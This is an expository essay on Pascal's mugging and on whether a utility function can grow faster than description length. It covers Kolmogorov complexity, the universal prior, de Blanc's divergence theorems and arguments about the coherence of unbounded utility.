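# Whether the value of a world can outgrow the length of its description

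## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger stops a passer-by and asks for five dollars. He says that if she refuses, he will use magic powers from outside their simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

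3^^^^3 is a finite whole number, though far too large to write out. Hardly anyone would believe the stranger, but the standard method for choosing under uncertainty is to weight each possible result by its probability, and even a minute probability of 3^^^^3 deaths seems to outweigh five dollars. Yudkowsky's example of such a probability is a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. That fraction multiplied by 3^^^^3 is, for all practical purposes, still 3^^^^3.

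The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God, however small that chance is. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that their infinite rewards cancel. Finite numbers do not cancel as easily. Some readers of the post objected that the stranger might just as well kill the 3^^^^3 people because she paid. Her decision does depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities, but unless that difference is zero or about as small as 1 in 3^^^^3, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives a number that outweighs everything else. One reader suggested that the difference is not zero, since people do what they say they will somewhat more often than chance would predict.

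Yudkowsky did not conclude that she should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality, and that he had no satisfactory answer. His practical worry was an artificial agent that would follow the calculation whatever the result, with no instinct to dismiss the stranger. The difficulty is more general, because a few words can pick out a world of almost any size. If the value at stake grows with the size of the world, and the improbability grows only with the length of the description, then for some worlds the value will outweigh the improbability.

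### Large numbers with short names

The stranger's number uses up-arrow notation, a shorthand that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation. 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, and the rule is to work it out from the top down:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

(The order matters. From the bottom up, the same three 3s would give 27^3, a mere 19,683.) Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

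3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987

This is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. A tower of only four 3s equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. With five 3s, the number of digits is itself a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow. In the list that begins 3, 3^^3, 3^^^3, each entry is the height of the tower of 3s that equals the next entry. 3^^^^3 is the entry at position 3^^^3.

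### Description length

The description length of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. Here x can be any string of symbols, such as a number, a text, or a complete account of how things could turn out. From here on, "outcome" and "world" both mean such an account. K(x) is also called Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at it in the 1960s, as did Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently. A row of 10,000 ones has a small K because a short loop prints it, while a row of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has a large K.

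K counts only the length of the program. It ignores how long the program runs and how much memory it needs, and this is what makes the stranger's threat cheap to describe. A complete Python program for 3^^^3 fits on two lines:

```
def f(n,b):return 3*b if n<1 else 3 if b<2 else f(n-1,f(n,b-1))
print(f(3,3))
```

That is 77 characters, or about 600 bits at eight bits a character. No physical computer could finish running it, but that doesn't affect K. Changing the first 3 in the last line to a 4 makes the program describe 3^^^^3 instead, at no extra length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) makes the point with towers of 2s. A tower k levels high has a description of about log k bits plus a constant (logarithms here are to base 2), so a tower of a million 2s needs roughly twenty bits more than the constant.

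Most numbers have no such shortcut, which can be proved by counting. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one thing, so there are too few short programs to describe most long strings. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) states that fewer than 1 in 2^k of all n-bit strings have a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. A 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to write in binary, and fewer than one such number in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits, or about six digits. So a typical 100-digit number needs about 100 digits of description, while 3^^^3, whose digits would not fit in the observable universe, needs a few dozen symbols. Spoken numbers vary in the same way. "One billion" is quicker to say than 1,735,268,394, an example from *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald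 and Vitányi, 2008).

K depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant. This result, called the invariance theorem, holds because a program in one language can translate and run programs written in another. Suppose the shortest Java program for some x has length L. A programmer can write a LISP program that translates and runs any Java program. Putting this translator in front of the Java program gives a LISP description of x whose length is L plus the length of the translator. The translator is the same for every x, so K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most that fixed amount. The same argument works in the other direction.

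*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces Kolmogorov's expectation that the constant would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable languages. Nothing guarantees this for unreasonable languages, since anyone can design one in which a chosen 300-digit number has a one-symbol name. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi think that the exact value of K for a single string means little, and that the theory is mainly useful for describing how K grows as strings get longer. Whether value can outgrow description length is also a question about growth, since it concerns infinitely many worlds and adding or subtracting a fixed number of bits doesn't change the answer.

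K is not computable, which will matter later. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in finite time. (For a function whose values are real numbers, such as a utility function, the program only needs to reach any accuracy one asks for.) If K were computable, a programmer could take the program that calculates it and add a few lines that try the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until one has K above a million, then print that number. Writing "a million" into the program takes about 40 bits, and everything else in it has a fixed length. If the whole program is shorter than a million bits, it has printed a number that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. If the fixed part is too long for that, a bigger threshold produces the same contradiction. A program can approach K from above, by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest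 one so far that has printed x, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached the true value.

### The universal prior

To assess the stranger's threat, we need some idea of how probable it was before he spoke. Bayesians treat learning as revising earlier probabilities in light of evidence, and they call the choice of starting probabilities the problem of the priors. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains one proposed answer, which is to give simpler hypotheses more probability and to measure simplicity by description length.

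Solomonoff's way of doing it starts with a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin to produce a program one bit at a time, and a computer runs it. Any particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^−L. The universal prior of x is the combined probability of all the programs that print x:

m(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p), over every program p that prints x

Short programs dominate this sum. The coding theorem puts m(x) within fixed factors of 2^−K(x), so each additional bit in the shortest description of x roughly halves its prior probability. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem with its constants.

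For this to work, the programs must be self-delimiting: each one marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and their coin-toss probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. Kraft's inequality says that the probabilities of any such set, even an infinite one, add up to at most 1. Without the restriction, Solomonoff's sum can be infinite, and Bédard shows that it is infinite for the older, unrestricted kind of program. The weights of self-delimiting programs behave almost like ordinary probabilities, except that they add up to somewhat less than 1 because some programs never halt. One can either rescale the weights or accept the shortfall.

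The universal prior is appealing because it looks like a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Hutter (2007), in a short guide also called *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes it as a compromise between Occam and Epicurus, who recommended keeping every explanation that fits. The prior gives everything a program can print a nonzero probability, but gives simple things more than complicated ones. It is also appealing because a predictor that uses the closely related prior on sequences soon predicts any computable sequence almost perfectly.

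Neth is not persuaded that this solves the problem of the priors. K is uncomputable, so the prior is too, and nobody can use it as it stands. Changing the language adds a constant to K and so multiplies probabilities by a constant; a difference of 100 bits can mean a factor of about 10^30. With enough data, the disagreement between two such priors almost surely fades, but the usable approximations to them need not converge. The dependence on language can be worse for choices than for predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed languages that make AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, behave absurdly. In one of these languages, AIXI sticks to an arbitrary plan as long as the plan yields reasonable reward, because its prior gives a very high probability to going to "hell" if it deviates.

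The prior for a world in which the stranger's threat is real depends on how many bits it takes to describe the simulation, his powers, and the number of victims. Yudkowsky grants that the powers would take far more bits to specify than the English phrase "magic powers" suggests. But they take the same number of bits however many victims the stranger claims. If he raises his claim from a thousand victims to 3^^^^3, the description grows by about 600 bits at most, judging by the Python program above, and the prior falls by a factor of about 10^185, which is tiny compared with the growth in the number of victims.

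By Hutter's bounds, K(N) is at least log N for most whole numbers N, and at most log N + 2 log log N for every N, give or take a constant. The prior for a typical N is therefore about 1/N or somewhat less, so probability shrinks at least as fast as the number grows. The exceptions are compressible numbers, which have short descriptions and therefore a prior above 1/N, and the stranger is free to pick one.

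### Expected utility

A utility function, or value function, gives every outcome a number. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The numbers must give the better of any two gambles the higher expected utility.

This turns a claim about how fast utility grows into a claim about which gambles a person would accept. Suppose no deaths have utility 0 and one death has utility −1. If ten deaths have utility −10, the person is indifferent between one certain death and a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths. If N deaths always have utility −N, she is indifferent between one certain death and a 1-in-N chance of N deaths, for every N, including 3^^^^3. Someone who rejects that indifference for large N has a utility function that isn't proportional to the number of deaths.

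Utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to the utility of every outcome adds 50 to the expected utility of every gamble, and doubling every utility doubles every expected utility, so neither change affects how the gambles rank. Temperature is similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees but always agree on which of two days was warmer. So it means nothing to say that a world has a utility of 3^^^^3 until someone has fixed two reference points, as the example above did with no deaths and one death. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every scale. If a person's choices between gambles make the step from no deaths to ten deaths ten times the step from no deaths to one, that ratio holds on any scale. Whether a utility function is bounded, meaning that it always stays between two fixed numbers, also doesn't depend on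 the scale. Its rate of growth depends on the scale only by a constant factor, so any comparison between utility and K has to leave a constant free.

### The two questions

A utility function U outgrows description length if, for every constant c, some outcome x has |U(x)| greater than c × K(x). A function that counts deaths does this, because K(N) is only about log N even when N has no special structure, and N eventually exceeds any multiple of log N.

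**Is a utility function that outgrows description length coherent?** A utility function has to rank gambles, so each gamble needs an expected utility. If a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, its expected utility is an infinite sum, which may diverge, meaning it has no finite total. Each term is roughly U(x) × 2^−K(x), so whether the sum diverges depends on how U(x) compares with 2^K(x), a far looser standard than c × K(x). Coherence also depends on whether the preferences behind the function are consistent with one another, whatever the prior.

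**By human values, can a world's value outgrow the length of its description?** The answer depends on what people care about, so a proof about sums would not settle it. Some writers hold that what people care about has no short description, a thesis known as the complexity of value. If they are right, a briefly described world, such as the stranger's, might never have more than a modest value or disvalue. But human values could also be complicated and still make 3^^^^3 deaths vastly worse than a billion.

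In the summer of 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff, and he published it in 2007. A reader commented that utility need not be bounded, so long as it grows no faster than the length of the shortest description. De Blanc turned the difficulty into a theorem about expected utilities that fail to converge. In December 2010, a writer using the name komponisto argued for a limit tied to description length in the post *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, and connected it with the complexity of human value.

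## Why expected value breaks down when utility outgrows description length

If an agent uses the universal prior and its utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the sum for its expected utility contains infinitely many terms of 1 or more, so the sum has no finite total. A short proof uses a program that searches for valuable worlds. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a more general proof, which accounts for what the agent has already observed and covers priors other than the universal one.

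### A program that searches for valuable worlds

Suppose a program has a whole number j written into it. The program goes through all possible outcomes, works out the utility of each, and prints the first one, x_j, that it can confirm is worth at least 4^j. The search always ends because utility has no upper limit.

Most of this program is the same for every j: the search loop, and the instructions for computing utility. The only other part is j itself, which takes about 2 log j bits in a self-delimiting program. One way to write it is to double every binary digit and finish with 01, so that 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 11001101. If C is the length of everything that doesn't depend on j, then K(x_j) is at most C + 2 log j. The prior probability of x_j is therefore at least 2^−C / j^2, and its term in the expected utility satisfies

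U(x_j) × m(x_j) ≥ 2^−C × 4^j / j^2

The factor 2^−C is tiny, but it never changes, and 4^j grows much faster than j^2. So the terms must pass 1 eventually. If C is 1,000 bits, the bounds come out as follows:

| j | Description length of x_j (at most about) | Term in the expected utility (at least about) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 bits | 3.7 × 10^−301 |
| 100 | 1,013 bits | 1.5 × 10^−245 |
| 508 | 1,018 bits | 0.25 |
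| 509 | 1,018 bits | 1.01 |
| 510 | 1,018 bits | 4.0 |
| 520 | 1,018 bits | 4 million |
| 600 | 1,018 bits | 4.5 × 10^54 |

The terms are negligible for hundreds of steps, pass 1 at j = 509, and then grow almost fourfold with each step. Different values of j can lead to the same outcome, since the first outcome worth at least 4^600 may also be the first worth at least 4^599. But each outcome has a finite utility, so the list must contain infinitely many different outcomes, and the sum diverges. If utility has no lower limit either, a program that searches for outcomes worth −4^j or less produces infinitely many terms of −1 or below.

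A complicated utility function takes a longer program to compute, which makes C larger. A larger C only delays the point at which the terms pass 1. If C is a billion bits, they pass 1 at j = 500,000,029.

Diminishing returns don't help either. Suppose a world with N happy lives is worth only log log N. A world worth 4^j then needs 2^(2^(4^j)) lives, and the program takes far longer to find one. But K doesn't depend on running time, so the longer search doesn't lengthen the description. Any computable utility function that rises without limit, however slowly, exceeds 2^K(x) for some worlds, and likewise exceeds any given multiple of K(x).

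### The theorem of 2007

The short proof concerns an agent that has observed nothing, but De Blanc proved that no finite amount of evidence eliminates the worlds that cause the trouble.

In his model, the environment is a function from natural numbers, which represent the agent's actions, to natural numbers, which represent the results. The utility function assigns a utility to each result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and wants to know the expected utility of an untried action k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far, each with positive probability.

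The prior must also have a computable floor, meaning that some program can take the text of any hypothesis and return a positive number no greater than that hypothesis's probability. For a universal prior, 2^−(length of the text) works. Priors that penalise length much more severely can also meet this condition, such as one that divides by a tower of 2s as high as the text is long. So a harsher penalty on length doesn't avoid the result if the penalty is computable.

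The proof needs a function that grows faster than any computable function. Tibor Radó introduced the best-known example, the busy beaver function, in 1962. In one version, BB(n) is the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before halting. Changing each 3 to a 9 in the last line of the 616-bit Python program given earlier makes it print a number that takes nine arrows to write, so BB(616) for Python is at least that large.

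De Blanc's version of the function, B, uses a numbered list of all programs. B(x) is the largest number that any program from 0 to x returns when given the input k, leaving out programs that never return anything. He first shows that B exceeds any computable function f infinitely often. Suppose B exceeded f at only finitely many points. Then adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program, number p, returns F(p) whatever its input. This program is one of those from 0 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

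The rest of the proof turns large numbers into valuable environments:

1. Take any program n from the list and build a new program, G(n), that describes an environment. If the agent repeats an action it has already tried, G(n) returns the recorded result. For any other action, G(n) runs program n on the input k, waits for it to return a number v, and then returns a result whose utility is at least v in absolute value. G(n) therefore fits everything the agent has seen.
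2. For each j, one of the programs from 0 to j returns B(j). Applying G to that program gives an environment in which action k has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value.
3. Turning n into G(n) only means adding some text, so a computer can do it without running program n. The floor on each probability is computable too. Hence there is a computable function q such that all the environments G(0) to G(j) that fit the data have a probability of at least 1/q(j).
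4. B exceeds q infinitely often. Whenever B(j) is greater than q(j), the environment from step 2 contributes a term of at least B(j)/q(j), which is more than 1 in absolute value.

(The paper has a small slip. De Blanc writes that G(n) is a legitimate hypothesis for every n, but if program n never halts, G(n) never returns a result for an untried action. The proof survives because step 2 only uses programs that halt.)

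A bounded utility function always has a finite expectation, because an average lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

### Repeated interaction

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that, like AIXI, repeatedly output an action and receive a perception from the environment. A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on the history so far. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

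No program can read an infinite sequence to the end. De Blanc therefore assumes only that some program can compute, from certain finite beginnings, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues. If these minimums can be arbitrarily high, the utility function is "computably unbounded from above".

The proof again uses B but constructs environments differently. For any target utility, a search program looks for a beginning that guarantees at least that much. Because the guarantee program may run forever on some beginnings, the search runs it on all of them in parallel, a few steps at a time, until one yields a high enough guarantee. The constructed environment plays back that beginning, which starts with everything the agent has already perceived, and then repeats one arbitrary perception forever. Bayes' rule can't lower the probability of such an environment, because the environment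 predicted all of the agent's evidence with certainty.

If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of any policy is therefore either undefined or plus infinity. It is plus infinity if, for instance, utility has a lower bound, because the negative terms cannot offset the positive ones. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expectation is either undefined or minus infinity. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expectation is undefined.

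### Why the agent cannot choose

The environments in the 2009 proof return the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so the expected utility of every policy includes the same infinite collection of huge terms. Paying the stranger, refusing, and handing him everything one owns all have infinite or undefined expected utility, which leaves the agent no basis for ranking them. The same problem arises without the stranger, because the sum already includes worlds like the one he describes.

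The agent can't solve this by cancelling the terms that are the same for every policy and comparing what is left, because in other environments the utility depends on the agent's actions. In some of these, paying the stranger leads to an enormous utility and refusing leads to nothing; in others, the reverse is true. Describing such an environment takes only a fixed number of extra bits. So the difference between the two policies contains infinitely many terms of 1 or more and infinitely many of −1 or less, and it has no total either.

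When the positive and the negative terms of an expected utility each add up to infinity, the result can depend on the order in which they are added, and hypotheses have no natural order. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, therefore requires a stronger property than convergence in some order, that the sum of P(x) × |U(x)| over all worlds be finite. An agent that starts with this property keeps it whatever finite evidence it receives, because evidence Y can multiply the probability of any world, and so the whole sum, by at most 1/P(Y). So a stranger's threat can't make the expectation diverge if the sum was finite beforehand. But for an agent with the universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function, the sum is infinite even before the threat.

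### Utility that depends on worlds

De Blanc suspected that the most questionable assumption in his 2009 paper was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. If utility depends on something else, his theorem doesn't apply, and whether the expectation is finite depends on the utility function.

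This matters for Pascal's mugging because the passer-by would never perceive the 3^^^^3 victims. The search program at the start of this section avoids the problem by evaluating complete worlds, but it ignores evidence. Kaarel's unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, considers both complete worlds and evidence.

Kaarel imagines that the universe is a computer program with two parts, a workspace that isn't real and a part that is. Everything the agent has observed is written directly into the program, so the hypothesis fits the evidence. The program then picks a number m, calculates m^^^m in the workspace, and simulates one long happy human life that many times. Kaarel assumes for now that utility is proportional to the number of lives, even if they are identical. The program is about C + log m long, where C is a very large constant, so its prior is about (2^−C)/m.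 The expected utility then includes 2^−C times the sum of (m^^^m)/m over all m, which diverges.

Even a very large C makes little difference. Suppose it takes 10^15 bits to record everything a person has observed. For m = 3, the program simulates 3^^^3 lives. The penalty of 2^(10^15) is smaller than a tower of five 3s, and 3^^^3 is a much taller tower.

Not everyone accepts that a second copy of the same life adds as much value as the first, and another version of Kaarel's argument doesn't assume it. In that version, the program searches its workspace for a universe of provably high utility and then makes it real. One problem, raised in the note, is that the program might have to simulate each universe to evaluate it, which would create the suffering in all the bad ones. To avoid this, it would need a way to prove that a universe is good without simulating it. The version with identical lives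 doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require a search.

### Histories with finitely many possible perceptions

A camera with a fixed number of pixels can only produce a finite number of different images. If an agent's perceptions are limited in this way, a utility function that is computable for every infinite sequence of perceptions has to be bounded.

To see why, suppose the utility function had no upper limit. There are only finitely many possible first perceptions, so at least one of them must allow arbitrarily high utilities. The same goes for the second perception after that one, then the third, and so on. These choices form an infinite sequence. However much of it a program has read, the utility could still be arbitrarily high, so no program can determine the utility of this sequence. That contradicts the assumption that the function is computable.

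De Blanc's 2009 theorem still applies to some agents of this kind, because it doesn't require utility to be computable. Let utility be the number of 1s before the first 0, and let the all-1s sequence have utility 0. Any beginning that contains a 0 fixes the utility, and the utilities fixed this way have no upper limit. But the function isn't computable, because no finite part of the all-1s sequence shows that a 0 will never come. De Blanc also allows perceptions to be any natural numbers, and then even a computable utility function can be unbounded.

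Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalised AIXI from maximising rewards to maximising other utility functions, without citing de Blanc. Their main existence result is that a best policy exists when there are finitely many actions and perceptions and utility is continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. By the argument about the camera, every utility function that meets these conditions is bounded, so the result doesn't cover unbounded utility.

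Wyeth and Hutter focus mainly on the probability that goes missing because some hypotheses stop making predictions. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they evaluate policies with the Choquet integral, a generalised expectation. For bounded utilities, this amounts to assuming the worst about how the missing probability is distributed. For unbounded non-negative utilities, they note that the integral can be infinite, so this kind of pessimism does not always prevent divergence.

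One of their examples shows that an agent may have no best policy even when its expected utilities are finite. The agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time at which it first takes a certain action. It should take the action at some point, but whatever time it picks, waiting one step longer would be better. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it isn't continuous.

### Must utility be computable?

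The theorems can apply even if utility is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate the value of every world from its complete description. Human values may well be uncomputable in this sense. De Blanc's 2007 paper only requires the absolute value of utility to be at least as great as some unbounded computable function, which can be zero for nearly every outcome. For example, suppose a program can recognise worlds that contain N happy lives and nothing else, and such worlds are worth at least N. Then the expectation diverges, even if the value of every other world is uncomputable.

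Someone who appeals to uncomputability to avoid the result must therefore claim that no such recognisable family of ever-better or ever-worse worlds exists. This is true for some utility functions, such as utility equal to K, which de Blanc's 2009 paper mentions is unbounded but has a finite expectation. It isn't true for a function that counts deaths.

### Must every computable environment have some probability?

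The LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* attempts to refute the theorem with an unbounded utility function whose expectation is finite. It assigns probability 3/4^i to hypothesis i in an infinite list, and these probabilities add up to 1. Under hypothesis i, the result of any action is at most 2^i. Utility equals the result, so it has no upper limit, but the expected utility is at most the sum of 3 × 2^i/4^i, which is 3.

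The arithmetic is right, but the example breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The agent's list of hypotheses must include every computable function that agrees with the results so far. One commenter took the fourth hypothesis on the list and changed its results for all the actions the agent hadn't yet tried. The altered function fits the evidence as well as the original, so the agent must consider it too. The writer accepted the correction.

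Another commenter pointed out that the example would work if the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses that have nothing in their favour except that no evidence has ruled them out. He cited the hypothesis that the laws of physics always hold except on October 21, 2011. De Blanc also lists a smaller set of hypotheses as a possible solution.

An agent can have a finite expected utility even when its possible payoffs are unbounded. Suppose it is certain that a fair coin will determine its payoff, and that a run of n heads before the first tails is worth n. The run could be of any length, but the agent's expected utility is exactly 1. Now suppose the agent gives some small probability to the coin being rigged, and spreads that probability over possible run lengths, favoring those that a short program can describe. Runs such as 3^^^3 heads have short descriptions and enormous payoffs,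 and they make the expectation diverge. To prevent this, the agent has to give most of these possibilities a probability of exactly zero, or at least one far lower than their simplicity would suggest. If it chooses zero, it can never come to believe that the coin is rigged in one of the excluded ways, however many heads it sees, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the theorem was easy to oversell, because it requires a computable floor on the probability of every program, including programs that may not describe an environment. The proof does depend on this. Another participant proposed a prior that divides each hypothesis's probability by its utility, which would make the sum converge. No general method can calculate that prior, since calculating a utility may mean running a program that never halts. But requiring a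 computable floor is natural for the universal prior, which depends on the lengths of programs, and a computer can measure those without running the programs.

Another complaint in the same discussion was that sums over an infinite future are fantasy mathematics, and that hardly anything after the heat death of the universe matters. This objection doesn't apply to the 2007 theorem, in which the agent takes one action and gets one result. The infinite sum is over hypotheses, not time, so ignoring the distant future doesn't change it. It also makes no difference if the actual universe is finite, as long as the agent gives some probability to larger ones.

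The agent could avoid infinite sums by considering only programs of up to a million bits. There are finitely many of these, so every policy would have a finite expected utility and the agent could rank its policies. But some of these programs describe worlds with utilities not far short of the busy beaver function at a million. Each program has a prior of at least 2^−1,000,000, and utilities of that size remain enormous even when multiplied by so small a number. The ranking would therefore depend almost entirely on what each policy achieves in the most extreme worlds under the cutoff. Raising the cutoff to two million bits would add still more extreme worlds and could change the ranking completely.

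## Whether unbounded utility is incoherent in itself

De Blanc's theorem applies to an unbounded utility function combined with a prior that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability. A person with the same utility function who is certain that a coin is fair can have a finite expected utility. So the theorem doesn't settle whether unbounded utility is a mistake under every prior.

People who call unbounded utility incoherent may mean that some gambles have no defined expectation, which could be a fault in the formula rather than in anyone's preferences. They may also mean that the preferences break an axiom every rational person should obey, or that someone with these preferences would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose overall. Whether any of these objections is correct depends on which gambles the person has to rank.

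### Gambles with finitely many prizes

The usual foundation for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then putting A in B's place inside a larger gamble improves the larger gamble.
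- The Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone who satisfies all four ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some utility function.

These axioms cover gambles with finitely many prizes, and they allow unbounded utility. A person who ranks such gambles by the expected number of lives saved satisfies all of them. Each expectation is a finite sum of finite numbers, so it is finite, and ranking by finite numbers is complete and transitive. Independence holds because a 10% chance of gamble A adds a tenth of A's expectation to the larger gamble. The Archimedean axiom holds too. This person is indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives, which may be odd but doesn't violate any of the axioms.

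### The St Petersburg gamble

The problem arises with gambles that have infinitely many possible prizes. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin, who always values two dollars twice as much as one, however rich she is. She finds a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble at an auction. The seller will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

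Half the time the ticket pays only $2, and the chance of more than $1,000 is 1 in 512. But each flip adds a dollar to the expectation:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + ... = $1 + $1 + $1 + ...

Lin can see that no price is too high without using the infinite sum. A shortened gamble, which pays nothing unless heads comes within 20 flips, is worth $20 to her. The full ticket always pays at least as much as the shortened one and sometimes more, so it is worth more than $20. The same comparison with a million flips shows that it is worth more than a million dollars.

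Yet the ticket always pays a finite sum. Lin gets $16 if the first heads comes on the fourth flip, and about $1.1 trillion if it comes on the fortieth. Whatever the result, she values her winnings less than the unplayed ticket, so learning the result always disappoints her.

Calling the ticket infinitely valuable doesn't help. Suppose something were better to her than every finite sum; Russell and Isaacs suggest true love. Keeping it is surely better than trading it for a ticket that can only pay a finite sum, so the ticket is worth less than that. No outcome, real or imagined, is worth exactly as much as the ticket, even if utilities can be hyperreal or surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities.

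Diminishing returns on money only change the prizes the seller has to offer. If the utility of money is its logarithm to base 2, then prizes of $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The seller can keep doubling the utility forever unless utility has an upper limit.

### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proposed axioms that also cover gambles with infinitely many prizes. They imply that utility is bounded, and a small change to Lin's ticket shows why.

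Savage's sure-thing principle lets a person compare two gambles while ignoring any event in which they have the same result. Under another of his axioms, if a gamble is at least as good as every prize that a second gamble could give, it is at least as good as the second gamble.

Suppose a spoiled ticket pays nothing if the first flip is heads and otherwise pays the same as Lin's. It too is better than every finite sum, since each later flip still adds a dollar to its expected value. Each ticket is therefore at least as good as every prize the other could pay, which makes them equally good. But the tickets differ only when the first flip is heads, in which case the spoiled one pays $2 less, so it is worse by the sure-thing principle. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who obeys Savage's axioms must have a bounded utility function.

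How much this proves depends on whether a rational person must rank every gamble that anyone can define. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced the bound with a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, a strict preference between gambles must still hold after their most extreme prizes are cut off, provided the cutoff is far enough out. This allows unbounded utility with any gamble whose expectation is finite, such as one with a normal distribution. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* also accepts Savage's proof but amends the axioms. The new axioms allow all the preferences that Savage's allow, with the same probabilities and utilities, and also some preferences with unbounded utility.

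### Christiano's impossibility results

The AI researcher Paul Christiano derived a contradiction from much less. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, doesn't assume that a utility function exists, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. He needs three properties:

- Antisymmetry: A and B are never each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: one can list outcomes without end so that every outcome is more than twice as good as its predecessor. "More than twice as good" means that a half chance of the next outcome, with a fixed baseline otherwise, is better than the current one for certain.
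- Dominance: if every part of a gamble is replaced by something better, the whole gamble improves, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose the baseline is saving nobody and the outcomes are saving 1, 3, 9, 27 lives and so on. The table describes a single gamble in two ways.

| Chance | Prize | The same gamble, regrouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nobody saved | half chance of saving 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 saved | half chance of saving 3 |
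| 1/8 | 3 saved | half chance of saving 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 saved | half chance of saving 27 |

Both descriptions give a 1/4 chance of saving one life, a 1/8 chance of saving three, and so on, and a total chance of 1/2 of saving nobody. But the entry on the right is better than the prize on the left in every row. Dominance then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

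The regrouping in the proof rearranges only probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't matter. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted this step because rearranging an infinite sum that doesn't converge can produce nonsense, but the proof doesn't require adding up the utilities.

Unbounded utility causes a worse problem if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the number of flips determines how many people are saved or die. If the first heads comes on flip 1, one person is saved; on flip 2, three people die; on flip 3, nine are saved; on flip 4, 27 die; and so on. If we learn only that the first heads came on flip 1 or 2, the expectation is a third of a death. For flip 3 or 4 it is three deaths, and for flip 5 or 6 it is 27. The expectation is negative for every pair, so the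 gamble seems worse than nothing. But we could instead take flip 1 alone and pair the later flips as 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The expectation is then one person saved for flip 1, one for flip 2 or 3, nine for flip 4 or 5, and 81 for flip 6 or 7. With this grouping every expectation is positive, so the same gamble seems better than nothing.

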